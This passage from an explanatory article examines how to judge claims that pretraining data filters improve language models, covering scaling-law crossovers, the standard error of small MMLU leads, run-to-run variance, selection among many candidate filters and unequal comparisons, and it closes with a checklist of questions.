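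The better number of repetitions can also change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had lower loss with 36 repeats of a Wikipedia-based dataset than with 24, while an 80-million-parameter model had lower loss with 24, by 0.139.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked for reversals over a wider range. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of Common Crawl text, and fitted the loss for each version with

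$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Filtering and rewriting changed all five constants, so the curves for different datasets often crossed. The best dataset also depended on whether model size, text or compute was the limit. At the compute of today's large runs, the predicted best number of tokens per parameter differed by up to 182-fold between datasets, so a test at one fixed ratio can favor one of them.

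The paper's more dramatic figures need caution. It reports that removing exact duplicates left 83% of the data but cut the compute needed 100-fold, much more than the 12-fold saving Patel and Han found for six years of data improvements. The projected curves also extend to $10^{35}$ FLOPs, while training the largest model on the most tokens would take about $10^{22}$. Over that range, a small error in a fitted exponent leads to a very large error in the projection.

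### How large must a lead be?

The abstract of *FLUX* says that its data surpassed DCLM's on MMLU, with 32.14% against 31.98% for models with 3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.32\times0.68}{14{,}000}} \approx 0.39 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 0.56 points. The lead is 0.16 points, or about 22 questions, which is less than a third of that standard error.

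The standard error is somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions. But a lead of 0.16 points would reach two standard errors only if one model was right and the other wrong on fewer than 1% of questions, which is hardly plausible for two models that score only seven points above random guessing. The MMLU result therefore gives no reason to prefer either dataset. FLUX's lead of 1.44 points on the average of nine benchmarks is more convincing, because its standard error is at most about 0.6 points if the team used the full standard tests.

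This calculation covers only the variation from the choice of questions. Training again with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the data, also changes the score. Magnusson and colleagues found that, on most tasks, some datasets had standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs of 1-billion-parameter models. With that much variation, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a one-point difference would need about 32 runs per dataset to reach two standard errors. Averages over many tests vary less. The standard deviation of GneissWeb's average over 11 benchmarks was below 0.3 points, so a one-point gain can be meaningful with only a few runs.

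Testing many candidates and reporting the best one exaggerates the gain. If 16 filters were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the best would beat the worst by about 0.9 points on average. The scores of FineWeb's 16 candidate rules spanned that same range. Rerunning the winner with a different seed would give a fairer estimate of its gain.

A small lead in score can look large when it is reported as saved compute. In the OPUS experiments, doubling the number of random training tokens from 30 to 60 billion raised the larger model's average score by only about one point, so an error of one point can change the estimated saving by a factor of two. Wang and colleagues report that 30 billion tokens chosen by OPUS beat 200 billion tokens without selection, but over runs of equal length the larger model's average lead was only 2.2 points, by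 the higher of the paper's two figures. Similarly, FLUX's 1.44-point lead corresponds to a 34% saving in compute.

### Unequal comparisons

Some methods use more information about the tests than their competitors do. One of FLUX's two classifiers was trained to recognize text resembling the training questions of all nine benchmarks in its evaluation, while DCLM's classifier had no such examples. In the BETR experiments, which used the same approach as FLUX, targeting ten benchmarks raised scores on those ten but lowered them on 39 others. FLUX's average may therefore overstate its general advantage. Scores on benchmarks the classifier did not target would be better evidence.

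The FLUX comparison is fairer than many in one respect. FLUX's developers ran DCLM's pipeline on the same recent crawl that they used for their own data, instead of comparing their data with DCLM's published dataset, which uses older pages.

Using the same training settings for every dataset can still favor one, because the settings may suit it better. In DCLM's tests, a higher learning rate increased the lead of classifier-filtered text over unfiltered text from 2.7 to 4.4 CORE points. With repeated data, stronger weight decay alone reversed the ranking of DCLM-Baseline and RefinedWeb.

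Most comparisons also test models before fine-tuning, although most users only use them afterward. Text with many questions and answers can raise scores partly by teaching the format of a test, which any model could learn from fine-tuning. This may be why models trained on DCLM-Baseline clearly outscored those trained on FineWeb-Edu on MMLU only when they answered with a letter. Fine-tuning both models on the same practice questions before testing them would remove much of this advantage.

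Fine-tuning can also change which dataset looks best, as it did with data selected by EL2N, the score based on early prediction errors.

### What to check

These questions help in judging a claim that a filter improves a model:

- Did both models train for the same number of tokens, and did the comparison count the compute spent on filtering?
- Did both datasets start from the same raw pages, with the same extraction and duplicate removal?
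- Is the lead larger than the variation between repeated runs, and how many other filters did the team try?
- Did the team tune the learning rate and weight decay for each dataset?
- Did any test questions, or text chosen to resemble them, influence the filter or leak into the training data?
- Does the lead hold for a larger model, and after fine-tuning?
- Would the planned training run have to repeat the filtered text more often than the experiment did?
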